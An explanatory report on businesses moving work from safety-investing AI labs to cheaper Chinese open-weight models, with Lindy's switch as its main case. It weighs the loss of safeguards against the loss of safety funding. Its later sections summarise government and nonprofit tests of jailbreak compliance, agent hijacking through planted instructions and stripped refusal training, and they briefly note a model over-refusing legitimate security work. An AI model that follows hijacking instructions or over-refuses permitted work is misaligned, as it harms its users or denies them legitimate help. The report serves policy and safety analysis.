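# When customers leave safety-investing AI labs: harm through weaker safeguards and harm through lost safety funding

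## Two ways a change of AI provider can affect safety

Most businesses that build on large language models pay a developer such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind according to how much text they send to and receive from its models. Axios' *The revolt against U.S. AI labs* (2026) reported that a growing number of American companies moved part of this work to cheaper Chinese models that year. The labs losing the work spend substantially on AI safety, so their customers' departure could let more misuse through or leave less money for safety research. How much either effect matters depends on what changes when a customer leaves, and the startup Lindy has described its own departure in some detail.

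### Lindy's switch

Lindy, a San Francisco company of about 25 people, sells AI assistants that write emails and manage calendars. Its largest expense was its bill from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Chief executive Flo Crivello said in NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* that the bill exceeded payroll. In June 2026 he announced that Lindy had moved all its traffic to DeepSeek-V4, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, because it was about ten times cheaper. According to Quartz (2026), he called the move "a matter of survival for the business".

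Bruno Škvorc (2026), an engineer at Lindy, explains in *Migrating from Claude to DeepSeek* that the company had set its own prices betting that models would keep getting cheaper. Lindy switched most of the traffic it manages from Google's Gemini and Claude Sonnet to DeepSeek. Sonnet still runs when a user selects it or a task calls for a stronger model. The reported 100% refers only to the traffic Lindy had set out to move, where costs fell by about 90%.

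Škvorc also describes how Lindy chose its new model. Engineers replayed typical tasks on several candidates, tuned the prompts until DeepSeek's scores roughly matched the old set-up's, then released it to a small share of users and watched whether they kept using the product. An earlier candidate, Kimi K2.5, had passed the replayed tasks but failed with real users almost at once. These checks all concerned quality, and Škvorc mentions no test of how a candidate responds to a harmful request, which is unsurprising for a company that sells help with email. By his account, safeguards played no part in the decision to switch.

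### Who answers, who can see, who gets the money

Switching providers is a small software change. Lindy's program sends each request to an endpoint, the address of the service that runs the model, so switching means changing that address and the model name.

The model now answering is DeepSeek V4-Flash, an open-weight model. DeepSeek has published the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone with the hardware can run or alter it. Anthropic does not publish Claude's parameters. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* gives V4-Flash's size as 284 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active at a time.

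Lindy rents V4-Flash from Atlas Cloud, a host (a company that runs open-weight models made by others and sells access to them). The same nominal model scored differently from one host to another, and Škvorc guesses that some hosts were serving compressed versions or had faulty software. His conclusion is about quality, but the host, as well as the developer, may plausibly affect how a model responds to dangerous requests.

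A different set of companies can now see the requests. Anthropic can monitor some of what Claude users type even when they reach Claude through another company. DigitalOcean, a cloud company that resells Claude, tells its customers that Anthropic normally deletes prompts and outputs after generation but may first run classifiers over them to detect violations of its usage policy. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention for safety review on its Fable models. Lindy's requests on the moved routes no longer pass through any such system. They go to Atlas Cloud, whose *Privacy Policy* places its services in the United States and limits stored content to what billing and troubleshooting require. Its *Data Deletion Policy* also allows it to keep records such as timestamps, token counts and account identifiers for purposes that include preventing abuse. Atlas Cloud forwards requests for some models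 to outside providers, and its open-ended list of examples includes OpenAI, Google and Alibaba Cloud but not DeepSeek. The Decoder's *AI startup Lindy ditched Claude entirely for Deepseek* reports that a US company hosts Lindy's DeepSeek model on US soil. If Atlas Cloud runs the model itself, DeepSeek does not see what Lindy's users write, and only Lindy and Atlas Cloud could notice a user preparing a fraud.

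Price matters too. AI companies bill by the token, a unit of text equal to roughly three quarters of an English word. *After the AI binge, companies balk at soaring bills* (AFP, 2026) notes that an agent, a system that carries out tasks instead of only answering, can use dozens of times more tokens on one job than a simple chat message does. Small differences in token price therefore become large differences in the bill. *Thrift-maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (Constantin, 2026, reprinted by ChinaTechNews) reports that in July 2026 about 750,000 words of output cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable and 87 cents from DeepSeek's larger V4-Pro.

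Lindy had been paying for Sonnet and Gemini, and its saving was closer to ten to one. For every dollar it used to spend on the routes it moved, it now pays the host about ten cents and keeps the other ninety. DeepSeek may get nothing, because its model card lists the weights under the MIT License, which lets others use them commercially without a fee. So an American lab can lose revenue this way without a Chinese lab gaining any.

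### Where a departing customer can go

A host is one of three destinations. The customer can also buy directly from the cheaper developer. The requests then go to the developer's own endpoint under the developer's terms, and the developer earns the fee. In *DeepSeek* (2025), the law firm Ropes & Gray warned business users that DeepSeek's privacy policy gave the company broad rights over the data it collected, and that no enterprise version with different terms yet existed. Some American firms accept the arrangement anyway. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at Ramp, a company that tracks business spending, wrote of firms exchanging US data with servers in China, in a post that appears in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Is Too Expensive, Microsoft's AI Chief Warns*.

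The remaining option is to download the weights and run the model on machines that the customer controls. The customer then pays no per-token fees, though it has to obtain the hardware, and nobody outside sees its requests. Quartz reports that businesses can avoid sending data to China if they host a Chinese model themselves or reach it through an intermediary. Running the model itself gives an honest business privacy, but it also means that no outsider can see when a dishonest user misuses the model. The only safeguard left is whatever caution the developer trained into the model, and someone with the weights can try to train that out.

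Many customers move only part of their work away from a lab. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, put the cost of building a web browser from scratch at a little over $10,000 if OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did all the work. Constantin reports that splitting the work between Cursor's own model and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 cut the cost to $1,339. Anthropic keeps the customer in such an arrangement, but only for the part of the job that justifies its price.

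### What "safety-investing" means

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are safety-investing labs because they spend substantially on three kinds of work. Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, for example. Safeguards are measures that stop or detect misuse, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring accounts and checking identities.

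The label "safety-investing" describes a lab's spending and does not certify that the lab is safe. Many people who follow these companies would object to any suggestion that it does. In *AI #192*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls Anthropic a frustrating company whose actions often seem in tension with each other, and says that its messages to investors differ from its other rhetoric. The same issue discusses press coverage of OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers. In *AI #196*, Mowshowitz describes critics who accuse Anthropic of planning to hand power over to AI systems. His own complaint is that Anthropic has no plan, and he notes that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has answered the latest accusations at length.

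These disputes are mostly about what the spending achieves. If a lab's safety work prevents little harm, losing some of the funding for it matters little. Cheaper providers also have some safeguards. Atlas Cloud's *Policies & Agreements*, for example, lists an acceptable use policy that limits what customers may build. The effect of a switch on misuse therefore depends on how the new provider's safeguards compare with the old one's.

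### The two channels as products of factors

Usage-layer harm is the extra harm caused by a less-guarded model handling requests that a well-guarded model used to handle. Funding-layer harm is the extra risk that results when a lab loses revenue and therefore does or funds less safety work. Each can be written as a product of factors, so that each factor can be debated separately. The two products serve only to organize this comparison and do not come from a published risk model.

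> Usage-layer harm = misuse attempts at the guarded lab × share that moves because of the switch × rise in the chance of success × harm per success

Misuse attempts at the guarded lab are the requests for harmful help that its models receive over some period, such as a year. Losing honest traffic doesn't change this number. In a case like Lindy's, the misuse attempts would come from the company's users, such as someone who wants the assistant to write phishing emails.

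The share that moves because of the switch is the fraction of those attempts that end up at a less-guarded model and would not have got there otherwise. The last condition matters because would-be misusers who find one route blocked often look for another, which is called displacement. A fraudster who would have gone to DeepSeek anyway, for example, does not count towards the harm from Lindy's decision.

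The rise in the chance of success is an attempt's chance of succeeding with the new model minus its chance with the old one. Weaker safeguards increase this difference, but a less capable model reduces it because its help is less useful to a criminal. The reduction depends on the capability lag, which is the time a cheaper or open-weight model takes to match a closed frontier model's abilities. Experts in NPR's report put the Chinese models six to 12 months behind, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution put them six to nine months behind, according to Quartz. For a task that only the newest models can do, switching could even lower the chance of success.

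Harm per success is the average damage, in money or in lives, from an attempt that works.

If the most dangerous misusers are also the most willing to change provider, multiplying the average share that moves by the average harm underestimates the harm. Calculating the product separately for each kind of misuse and adding the results corrects this.

> Funding-layer harm = revenue lost × pass-through × risk averted per dollar of safety work

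Lost revenue includes both the income a lab loses when customers leave for cheaper providers and the income it gives up to keep the customers who stay. The Decoder reports that Crivello has said he would return if Anthropic cut its prices. In September 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI cut prices under pressure from cheaper Chinese competitors, according to CzechCrunch's *Válka o AI se už měří na minuty*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol costs half as much as its predecessor. Unless the lower price attracts enough new use to make up the difference, a cut like this reduces the lab's revenue even though every request still goes through its safeguards. Funding-layer harm can therefore occur without any usage-layer harm.

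Pass-through is the share of lost revenue that comes out of safety spending. It is low if investors cover the shortfall or managers protect the safety teams, and high if managers cut those teams first.

Risk averted per dollar of safety work is the reduction in expected harm that the lost dollars would have bought. The average across all of the lab's safety spending is the wrong figure to use, because a lab under pressure may drop only its least useful projects. This factor is probably the hardest of the seven to measure. The product of the seven factors also doesn't account for the possibility that a lab with less revenue would build powerful models more slowly, which could itself raise or lower risk.

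When a customer leaves, the two kinds of harm depend on different things. If the customer had a very large bill and harmless users, its departure matters almost entirely because of the lost safety funding. The departure of a tiny customer with a few malicious users matters almost entirely because of misuse. Token counts and lost revenue are of little use for estimating harm from misuse unless we know what the customer's requests were for.

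### Everyday harm and catastrophic risk

Fraud and common malware do damage every day, but banks, police forces and security teams can contain much of it. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a much larger scale: mass casualties, the collapse of critical infrastructure, or loss of human control over AI. A change of provider may affect these two kinds of harm quite differently.

Everyday harms such as phishing involve many attempts, each of which does limited damage if it succeeds, so even a modest rise in the success rate can add up. A provider's lag in capability offers little protection, because writing a phishing email does not require the best model.

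For catastrophic misuse, the few people capable of attempting it matter far more than most users, and a success would do so much harm that even a slight change in their chances would matter. The lag could matter a great deal if the attempt needs an ability that only the newest models have. But someone determined enough to plan mass casualties needs only one way to get a model's help, and DeepSeek's weights were available for download whether or not Lindy used them. The share that moves because of the switch therefore needs the closest scrutiny.

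An AI system could escape human control while doing ordinary work, without anyone trying to misuse it. The usage-layer product covers only harm from misuse attempts, so it does not capture this danger. Alignment research addresses the danger directly, and a cut to that research would show up only in the funding-layer product.

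## How much usage has moved, and how much money

Lindy is one small company, but by autumn 2026 many others had made a similar switch, at least for part of their work. Most of the work that moved was cheap, so the labs lost a much larger share of tokens than of dollars. The token figures bear on usage-layer harm, and the dollar figures on funding-layer harm.

### Tokens and spending on the routers

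Most published usage figures come from routers, services that give a developer access to many companies' models through one account. Quartz reports that US companies sent 4.5% of their tokens on one router, OpenRouter, to Chinese models in the first half of 2025. From 8 February 2026 until Quartz's report in July, the share exceeded 30% every week and peaked at 46%.

The Chinese share is higher among OpenRouter's users worldwide. Journal du Net's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* (2026) found that Chinese models overtook American ones for good around 19 March and had nearly two thirds of the traffic by July. Free Chinese models made up only about 10% of traffic, so free access does not explain the rise. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup* (2026) reports that Chinese labs had 73% of tokens and American labs 19% in the latest week tracked as of 3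 December. It also reports that paid token use on OpenRouter grew 44-fold between early January and mid-November, while spending grew only 7.6-fold because the average price per token fell by 83%.

Vercel, a company that helps developers build and run applications, operates a router called AI Gateway and publishes a monthly index of tokens and spending. The index values every request at the model developer's list price, so its spending figures do not include private discounts. Its open-weight category covers four Chinese model developers: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai.

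| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11–13% | under 4% |
| June | 29% | under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |
| September | 71% | about 23% |

The June figures come from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), and the July figures from Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). The August figures come from TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, and the September figures from Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter. Vercel first put April's token share at 11%, but later reports give 13%.

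Anthropic collected 65% of spending on the gateway in July, with 30% of the tokens, and 64% in August. But Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel*, reporting on Vercel's November index, says that Anthropic's share had halved since December to about 32%, while OpenAI's had risen from about 9% to nearly 15%. The share of open-weight models rose to 23%, so they probably took more than half of what Anthropic lost.

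Anthropic's income through the gateway probably shrank that autumn, because total spending is unlikely to have grown fast enough to make up for Anthropic's smaller share. Nearly all of the drop in its share came after August. If the November index covers October, as the earlier pattern suggests, total spending on the gateway would have had to double in two months to keep Anthropic's income steady. Spending rose 37% in July, and two months at that pace would fall slightly short of doubling. The size of the decline is less certain, because Vercel sometimes revises its methods and earlier figures.

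### Why router data overstate the shift

Routers attract the customers who are most likely to switch. Easy switching is a large part of what a router sells, and changing models on Vercel's gateway, for example, takes one line of code. YipitData (2026) describes OpenRouter's users as probably price-sensitive and reports much faster shifts to cheap models there than in other customer segments.

OpenRouter's figures leave out everything customers buy directly from developers or through cloud platforms, along with all consumer apps, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). A company content with one lab also has less reason to use a router. OpenAI has never led OpenRouter's monthly ranking, probably because most of its customers go to it directly, according to Journal du Net.

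The money involved is also small. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) estimates OpenRouter's annualized revenue in July at $140 million, and Sacra's *AI Gateway Market Splits Into Three* puts OpenRouter's fee at roughly 5% of token spending. These estimates imply that customers spend about $2.8 billion a year through OpenRouter on all labs. Anthropic alone took in more than four times that amount in the second quarter of 2026.

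Misuse is also hard to estimate from token counts, because agents use so many tokens per job that tokens can rise without a similar rise in requests. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, which describes a Mozilla report, says that open models lead on OpenRouter in tokens but not in requests. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that only about one in eight enterprise customers on Vercel's gateway ran an open-weight model in June, although such models processed 29% of the tokens. A few heavy users can therefore shift a lot of tokens without shifting many harmful requests.

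Router data also miss open-weight models that companies run on their own machines. But figures from other sources still point to a smaller or later shift than router data do. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports on an index from Databricks, which sells data and AI software to large companies. Open-weight models processed 7.3% of enterprise tokens in the index in July and 30.9% in November. Vercel's gateway had reached a similar level in June, about five months before Databricks' customers did.

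Ramp, the spending tracker, counts companies instead of tokens, using card and invoice payments to model-serving platforms that offer hundreds of models, including open-weight and Chinese ones. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the share of AI-buying businesses paying such a platform rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July. The measure counts a firm that spends ten dollars the same as one that spends a million, and it misses companies that run downloaded models themselves. Ramp's customers are also mostly American. Still, 6.1% is far below the majority that a reader of router rankings might expect.

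### Which work moves and which stays

Businesses mostly move work that does not need the best model. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* lists routine coding, summarization, data extraction and customer service as work for cheaper systems, and the hardest problems as work for premium models. An AI investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95% of enterprise queries.

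Vercel saw the sharpest reversal in consumer-facing work. Google's share of all tokens on Vercel's gateway fell from nearly 40% in April to 11% in July. In personal assistants, the kind of product Lindy sells, Google's share of tokens fell by more than half in one month, while DeepSeek's more than tripled.

DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the gateway's coding tokens in July, but Anthropic collected more than 80% of the money spent on coding. Many developers seem to use a cheap model for simple steps and pay for Anthropic's models when a mistake would be serious.

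A customer that wants to save money without changing labs has more options at OpenAI than at Anthropic. In July, Anthropic's cheapest model on the gateway, Haiku 4.5, cost just over two thirds of the average price per token. OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano cost a sixth of the average, and DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost a sixteenth. Customers on Anthropic's most expensive models can still save by moving to a cheaper Anthropic model, although Vercel concludes that cutting costs on Anthropic means leaving it. When Anthropic released Opus 5 at about half the price of Fable 5, nine in ten teams using Fable 5 used it less, and TechCentral.ie reports that more of them moved to Opus 5 than to any other model.

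Customers have also begun to use cheaper developers' models for harder work. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2, both built for long agent tasks, cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models. Moonshot and Z.ai accounted for over 90% of the growth in open-weight models' share of spending in July. In August Thomson Reuters announced an in-house model, adapted from Alibaba's open Qwen, for document-review tasks it had previously run on Claude. Harvey, a legal software company, built a model on Kimi K3 that it says beats Fable 5 on complex legal tasks, Nolan reports.

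The price gap is narrower for this harder work. OpenRouter's data specialist told CNBC that open-source Chinese models cost 60% to 90% less than the top American ones, according to Quartz. But Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, according to an AFP report in TechCentral.ie. DeepSeek significantly raised the prices of its latest flagship models in mid-August, and DeepSeek's usage kept climbing, according to *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

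### From a shift in tokens to a shift in revenue

How much a lab loses when tokens leave depends on what those tokens cost compared with the rest of its sales:

> Share of revenue lost = share of tokens lost × (price of the departing tokens ÷ average price of all the lab's tokens before they left)

Scaled to 100 million tokens and $100 of spending, Vercel's July figures show open-weight models on its gateway processing 36 million tokens for $8.60. The closed labs, treated here as a single seller, processed the other 64 million for $91.40, or $1.43 per million. Their loss depends on what they would have charged for the 36 million tokens that open-weight models processed.

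| What the 36 million tokens would otherwise have been | Price per million | Revenue lost | Share of closed labs' revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average closed-model work | $1.43 | $51 | 36% |
| Work for Claude Haiku 4.5 | $0.67 | $24 | 21% |
| Work for GPT-5-Nano | $0.17 | $6 | 6% |
| Work that no one would have paid a closed lab to do | none | $0 | 0% |

The same 36% of tokens can therefore cost the labs anywhere from nothing to over a third of their revenue. Routine work moves first, so the actual loss for July is probably nearer the bottom of the table than the top.

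The last row may cover a lot of the traffic, because low prices make new uses worthwhile. Total volume on the gateway grew by 59% in July. The closed labs' share fell from 71% to 64% that month, but their token volume rose by about 43%.

The open-weight share of spending, 8.6% in July, is a poor estimate of the labs' loss because it measures what customers pay at the new, lower price. For each dollar of work Lindy moved to an open-weight model, its old suppliers lost the full dollar, but open-weight spending rose by only ten cents.

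### What the labs' own revenue shows

If a lab loses mostly cheap tokens, its revenue can keep growing while its share of tokens falls. Anthropic's revenue kept growing as its share fell. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* puts that revenue at $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and more than $11.5 billion in the second. TechCentral.ie reports growth of 145% in the second quarter and 45% in the third, which implies third-quarter revenue of nearly $17 billion. Quarterly revenue therefore rose by about $6.8 billion in the second quarter and about $5.2 billion in the third, so growth slowed in dollars as well as in percentage terms.

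More recent data suggest a further slowdown. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that among the American businesses Ramp tracks, spending on Anthropic's tokens rose by 0.5% in October and spending on OpenAI's by 2.1%. The average price per million tokens fell by 21% in a month, so customers could buy about a quarter more tokens for the same money. This is weak evidence because it covers one month in one sample, but it is consistent with the drop in Anthropic's share on Vercel's gateway.

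The prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing gives net revenue retention of approximately 900% as of September, the Indian Express (2026) reports. A group of customers that spent $100 a year earlier now spends about $900, after subtracting those who cut back or left. Even when retention is this high, a comparison across a whole year can hide a recent decline. A customer whose spending rose from $100 to $1,800 by June, and who then moved half of its work elsewhere, would still show retention of 900%.

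Anthropic's revenue also depends heavily on large accounts. Its five largest customers supplied about 36% of revenue in the first quarter and 21% in the third. Each of the five spent a record amount in the third quarter, so their share fell only because other customers' spending grew faster. By the revenue estimate above, the five paid roughly $3.5 billion that quarter, an average of about $700 million each. Lindy expected its switch to save it millions of dollars within months, so if one of the five left, Anthropic would probably lose as much revenue as if hundreds of customers like Lindy did. Kharazian finds similar concentration among Ramp's customers, where 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue from the group. Most of that 1% are venture-backed technology and finance companies, which could cut spending at the same time if investors became cautious.

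A large customer can cut back without canceling. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage. Some have promised a minimum amount, but others can send fewer requests.

Reported revenue also overstates what Anthropic loses when some of these customers leave. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that when a customer buys a dollar of Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole dollar as revenue and the cloud company's portion as a cost. OpenAI counts only its own portion, so losing similar cloud sales reduces its reported revenue by less.

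### Departures, price cuts and missing growth

Customers leaving outright seem to account for little of the lost revenue so far. Ramp's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) found that 93.2% of businesses paying for model-serving platforms in June also paid Anthropic, and 96.4% paid Anthropic or OpenAI. The typical platform customer spent $248 per employee on AI that month, about 23 times as much as the typical AI-buying business, and was increasing its spending. The cheap models may have let these companies do more without cutting their other AI purchases. But Ramp's count does not show how much of each customer's work has moved, so a company that shifts 90% of its requests elsewhere and keeps one Claude subscription still counts as paying Anthropic.

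Anthropic also gives up some revenue by enforcing its own rules. It estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies or commercial terms, The Indian Express reports. That is around $2 billion, based on the revenue figures above. Anthropic expects the proportion to fall as enforcement improves. A safety-investing lab is supposed to block these customers, so the lost revenue should not count as damage done by cheaper competitors.

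Price cuts reduce revenue from the customers who stay. Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September, so it would have to sell 25% more Opus tokens to earn the same amount. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model at the time, by 80%, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026). OpenAI would have to sell five times as many Luna tokens to earn the same amount.

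OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use of OpenAI's Luna on the platform grew 13.8-fold during a discount from 27 July to 14 August. If the discount was the full 80%, spending on Luna nearly tripled. Most of OpenAI's gain in share came from other labs, and nearly a third of the people who tried a discounted model kept using it. OpenRouter's customers are unusually sensitive to price, so the same discount probably brought in less new business elsewhere. When one safety-investing lab wins work from another by cutting prices, safety-investing labs as a group may earn less from that work, even though none of it has moved to a model with weaker safeguards.

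Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, told AFP that if usage keeps growing at its current rate, total spending on AI would hold up even after a 90% fall in prices. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) puts enterprise spending on AI at $177 billion for the year, more than four times the previous year's figure, though Menlo is an investor in Anthropic and stands to gain from a high estimate. Khan's argument is reassuring about the market as a whole, but it is little help in predicting how much of that market the safety-investing labs will keep.

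The largest loss may be spending growth that never happened. NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek To MiniMax* reports that Amazon, Cisco, Uber, Walmart and Meta have capped their employees' use of AI or pushed them towards cheaper models. If a company would have doubled its Claude budget but gives the extra work to DeepSeek instead, it appears in Anthropic's accounts as a steady customer. New kinds of work that go to other labs don't show up as losses either. Customer service and support teams' share of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, and Kharazian thinks much of their work suits cheaper, faster models.

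Missing growth is hard to measure because it depends on a guess about what would have happened otherwise. If Anthropic had repeated its second-quarter growth rate in the third quarter, its sales would have been about $28 billion instead of nearly $17 billion. Cheaper models are unlikely to explain the whole $11 billion gap, since few companies can more than double their sales every three months. Some customers also cut back because AI had not paid off, which they might have done even if no Chinese models had been on sale. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40% reported cost savings from AI of less than 10%.

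## Which safeguards a customer leaves behind

Most of the work that has moved is cheap and routine, but a criminal can send a harmful request through a cheap product as easily as an expensive one. Whether the request gets a useful answer depends on safeguards at several points between the user and the model. Some are part of the model and others are added by the company that runs it, so which safeguards remain depends on where the customer moves.

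### One request through a guarded endpoint

Suppose someone signs up for an email assistant that runs on Claude and asks it for a program that steals passwords.

The safeguard inside the model is refusal training, in which the developer gives the model many harmful requests and rewards it for declining them. This works best when the purpose of a request is obvious, and less well against jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) and requests that could just as easily come from an honest security researcher.

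Classifiers are separate models that check a request before the main model answers it, or the answer before the user sees it. They can stop a request that the main model would have accepted, so an attacker has to get past both models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several companies that added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

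Account monitoring catches misuse that a single request does not reveal. One phishing email might be material for a staff training course, but several hundred aimed at one bank's customers are not. The developer can then ban the account, though often only after the harm has begun. The 5% to 7% of revenue that Anthropic traced to rule-breaking customers came from accounts it had already been serving. Monitoring is also less precise when the user comes through another company's product, such as an email assistant. The developer's customer is then the company that sells the product, and the developer may not know which of that company's users typed the request.

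Identity checks and trusted-access programs limit who can use the most dangerous abilities. Anthropic first released its Mythos model to only a handful of trusted organizations, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both require organizations to register before they use the models most capable of exploiting software flaws. These checks apply only to the restricted models, so a company like Lindy, which ran on Sonnet and Gemini, gives up little of this protection when it leaves.

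Finally, a developer that finds a serious case can report it to the police or warn other AI companies. A warning can stop a banned user from opening an account elsewhere, which no other layer does. But the developer can report only what its monitoring has found.

| Safeguard | Cheaper developer's own service | Host | Customer's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Remains, at that developer's standard | Remains, unless the host alters the model | Remains until someone removes it |
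| Classifiers | Only if the developer runs them | Only if the host runs them | Only if the customer installs them |
| Monitoring and bans | Possible | Possible, within what the host stores | No outsider can do either |
| Identity checks | Possible | Possible | None, since anyone can download the weights |
| Reports to police and other firms | Possible | Possible | Only if the customer reports its own users |

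After switching models, the email company can keep any safeguards of its own, such as checking payment cards at sign-up or watching for users who send thousands of messages. These checks matter more after a switch because fewer others remain. A company that runs the model itself has to provide every safeguard, and eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists access controls, logging, monitoring and policy enforcement among its new responsibilities.

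A host like Atlas Cloud falls in between. It controls the endpoint, so it could run the same kinds of classifiers Anthropic runs and cut off a customer that breaks its rules. But it stores little of what users write, so it would have trouble noticing a slow pattern of misuse in one customer's traffic.

### Why only refusal training comes with the weights

Downloaded weights include the effects of refusal training but none of the software the developer runs around the model. The UK's AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access to the model. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot control access to other people's copies, correct weaknesses in them or withdraw them.

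Refusal training is also easy to undo. A model's refusals depend on the same parameters as the rest of its behavior, and anyone with a copy of the model can change those parameters through further training. Someone who wants to misuse a model may not need to retrain it themselves. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* counts, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, thousands of versions with the refusals already removed.

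In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues compared the dangerous biochemical and cyber capabilities of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with and without safeguards. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, and the difference grew with model size. Small models have little dangerous knowledge to withhold, so removing safeguards becomes more useful to a malicious user as open-weight models improve.

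But a user of the email assistant can't retrain a model that runs on a host's servers, so the refusals stay in place. The gap then depends on how well they work compared with the old provider's safeguards.

### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

The best-known comparison comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests commercial AI systems. In September 2025, it published results comparing three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights. The results therefore exclude any filters that DeepSeek applies on its own service.

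CAISI gave the models overtly malicious requests with a common jailbreak. R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the US reference models. In this test and those that follow, a request counts as successful when the model provides the help, whether or not a crime based on that help would work.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which someone plants malicious instructions in material an agent will read, such as an email or a website, to divert it from its user's task. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on the US frontier models. In the simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords.

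Hijacking changes the earlier conclusion that a customer with harmless users matters mostly for its money. In a hijacking, an outsider attacks an honest user by sending them an email. When Lindy moves its assistants to a new model, anyone who attacks Lindy's users by email is now attacking that model, without having chosen it. Nearly all of these attempts therefore reach the new model because of the switch, so displacement does not reduce the harm.

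DeepSeek has replaced all three of these models. CAISI's later evaluations of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking (December 2025) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) did not test compliance with malicious requests or resistance to hijacking. The first covered capability and censorship, and the second covered capability and cost.

### Newer models, mixed results

CAISI examined safeguards again in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without added filters, as a self-hosting customer might, and tested the American models with their classifiers on, as the public gets them.

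GLM-5.2 did much better than the old DeepSeek models on plainly malicious requests. CAISI tested it on 30 such requests, for tasks such as developing attack software and evading defenses. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. Jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so some were probably of little use to an attacker.

The refusals disappeared when the harmful purpose was not stated. CAISI assigned ten tasks that involved building working attacks on known software flaws, and the model refused none. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models in the test. Z.ai had published no results from safeguard tests of the model.

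None of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks worked against GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that kept searching for better attacks. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed models. A customer that chooses GLM-5.2 over an older DeepSeek model may therefore avoid much of the hijacking risk that CAISI found in 2025.

SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, found a similar split on technical tasks. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it. Security researchers do much of the same work as attackers, so these results don't measure misuse alone, and a model that refuses everything turns away both groups.

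Moonshot's larger Kimi K3 gave a similar result in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. The two institutes ran the American models with system-level safeguards off to compare ability, so the assessment does not show how their refusal rates differ from Kimi K3's. UK AISI also found that safeguards barely interfered with its own cyber tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

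### Tests on the developers' own services

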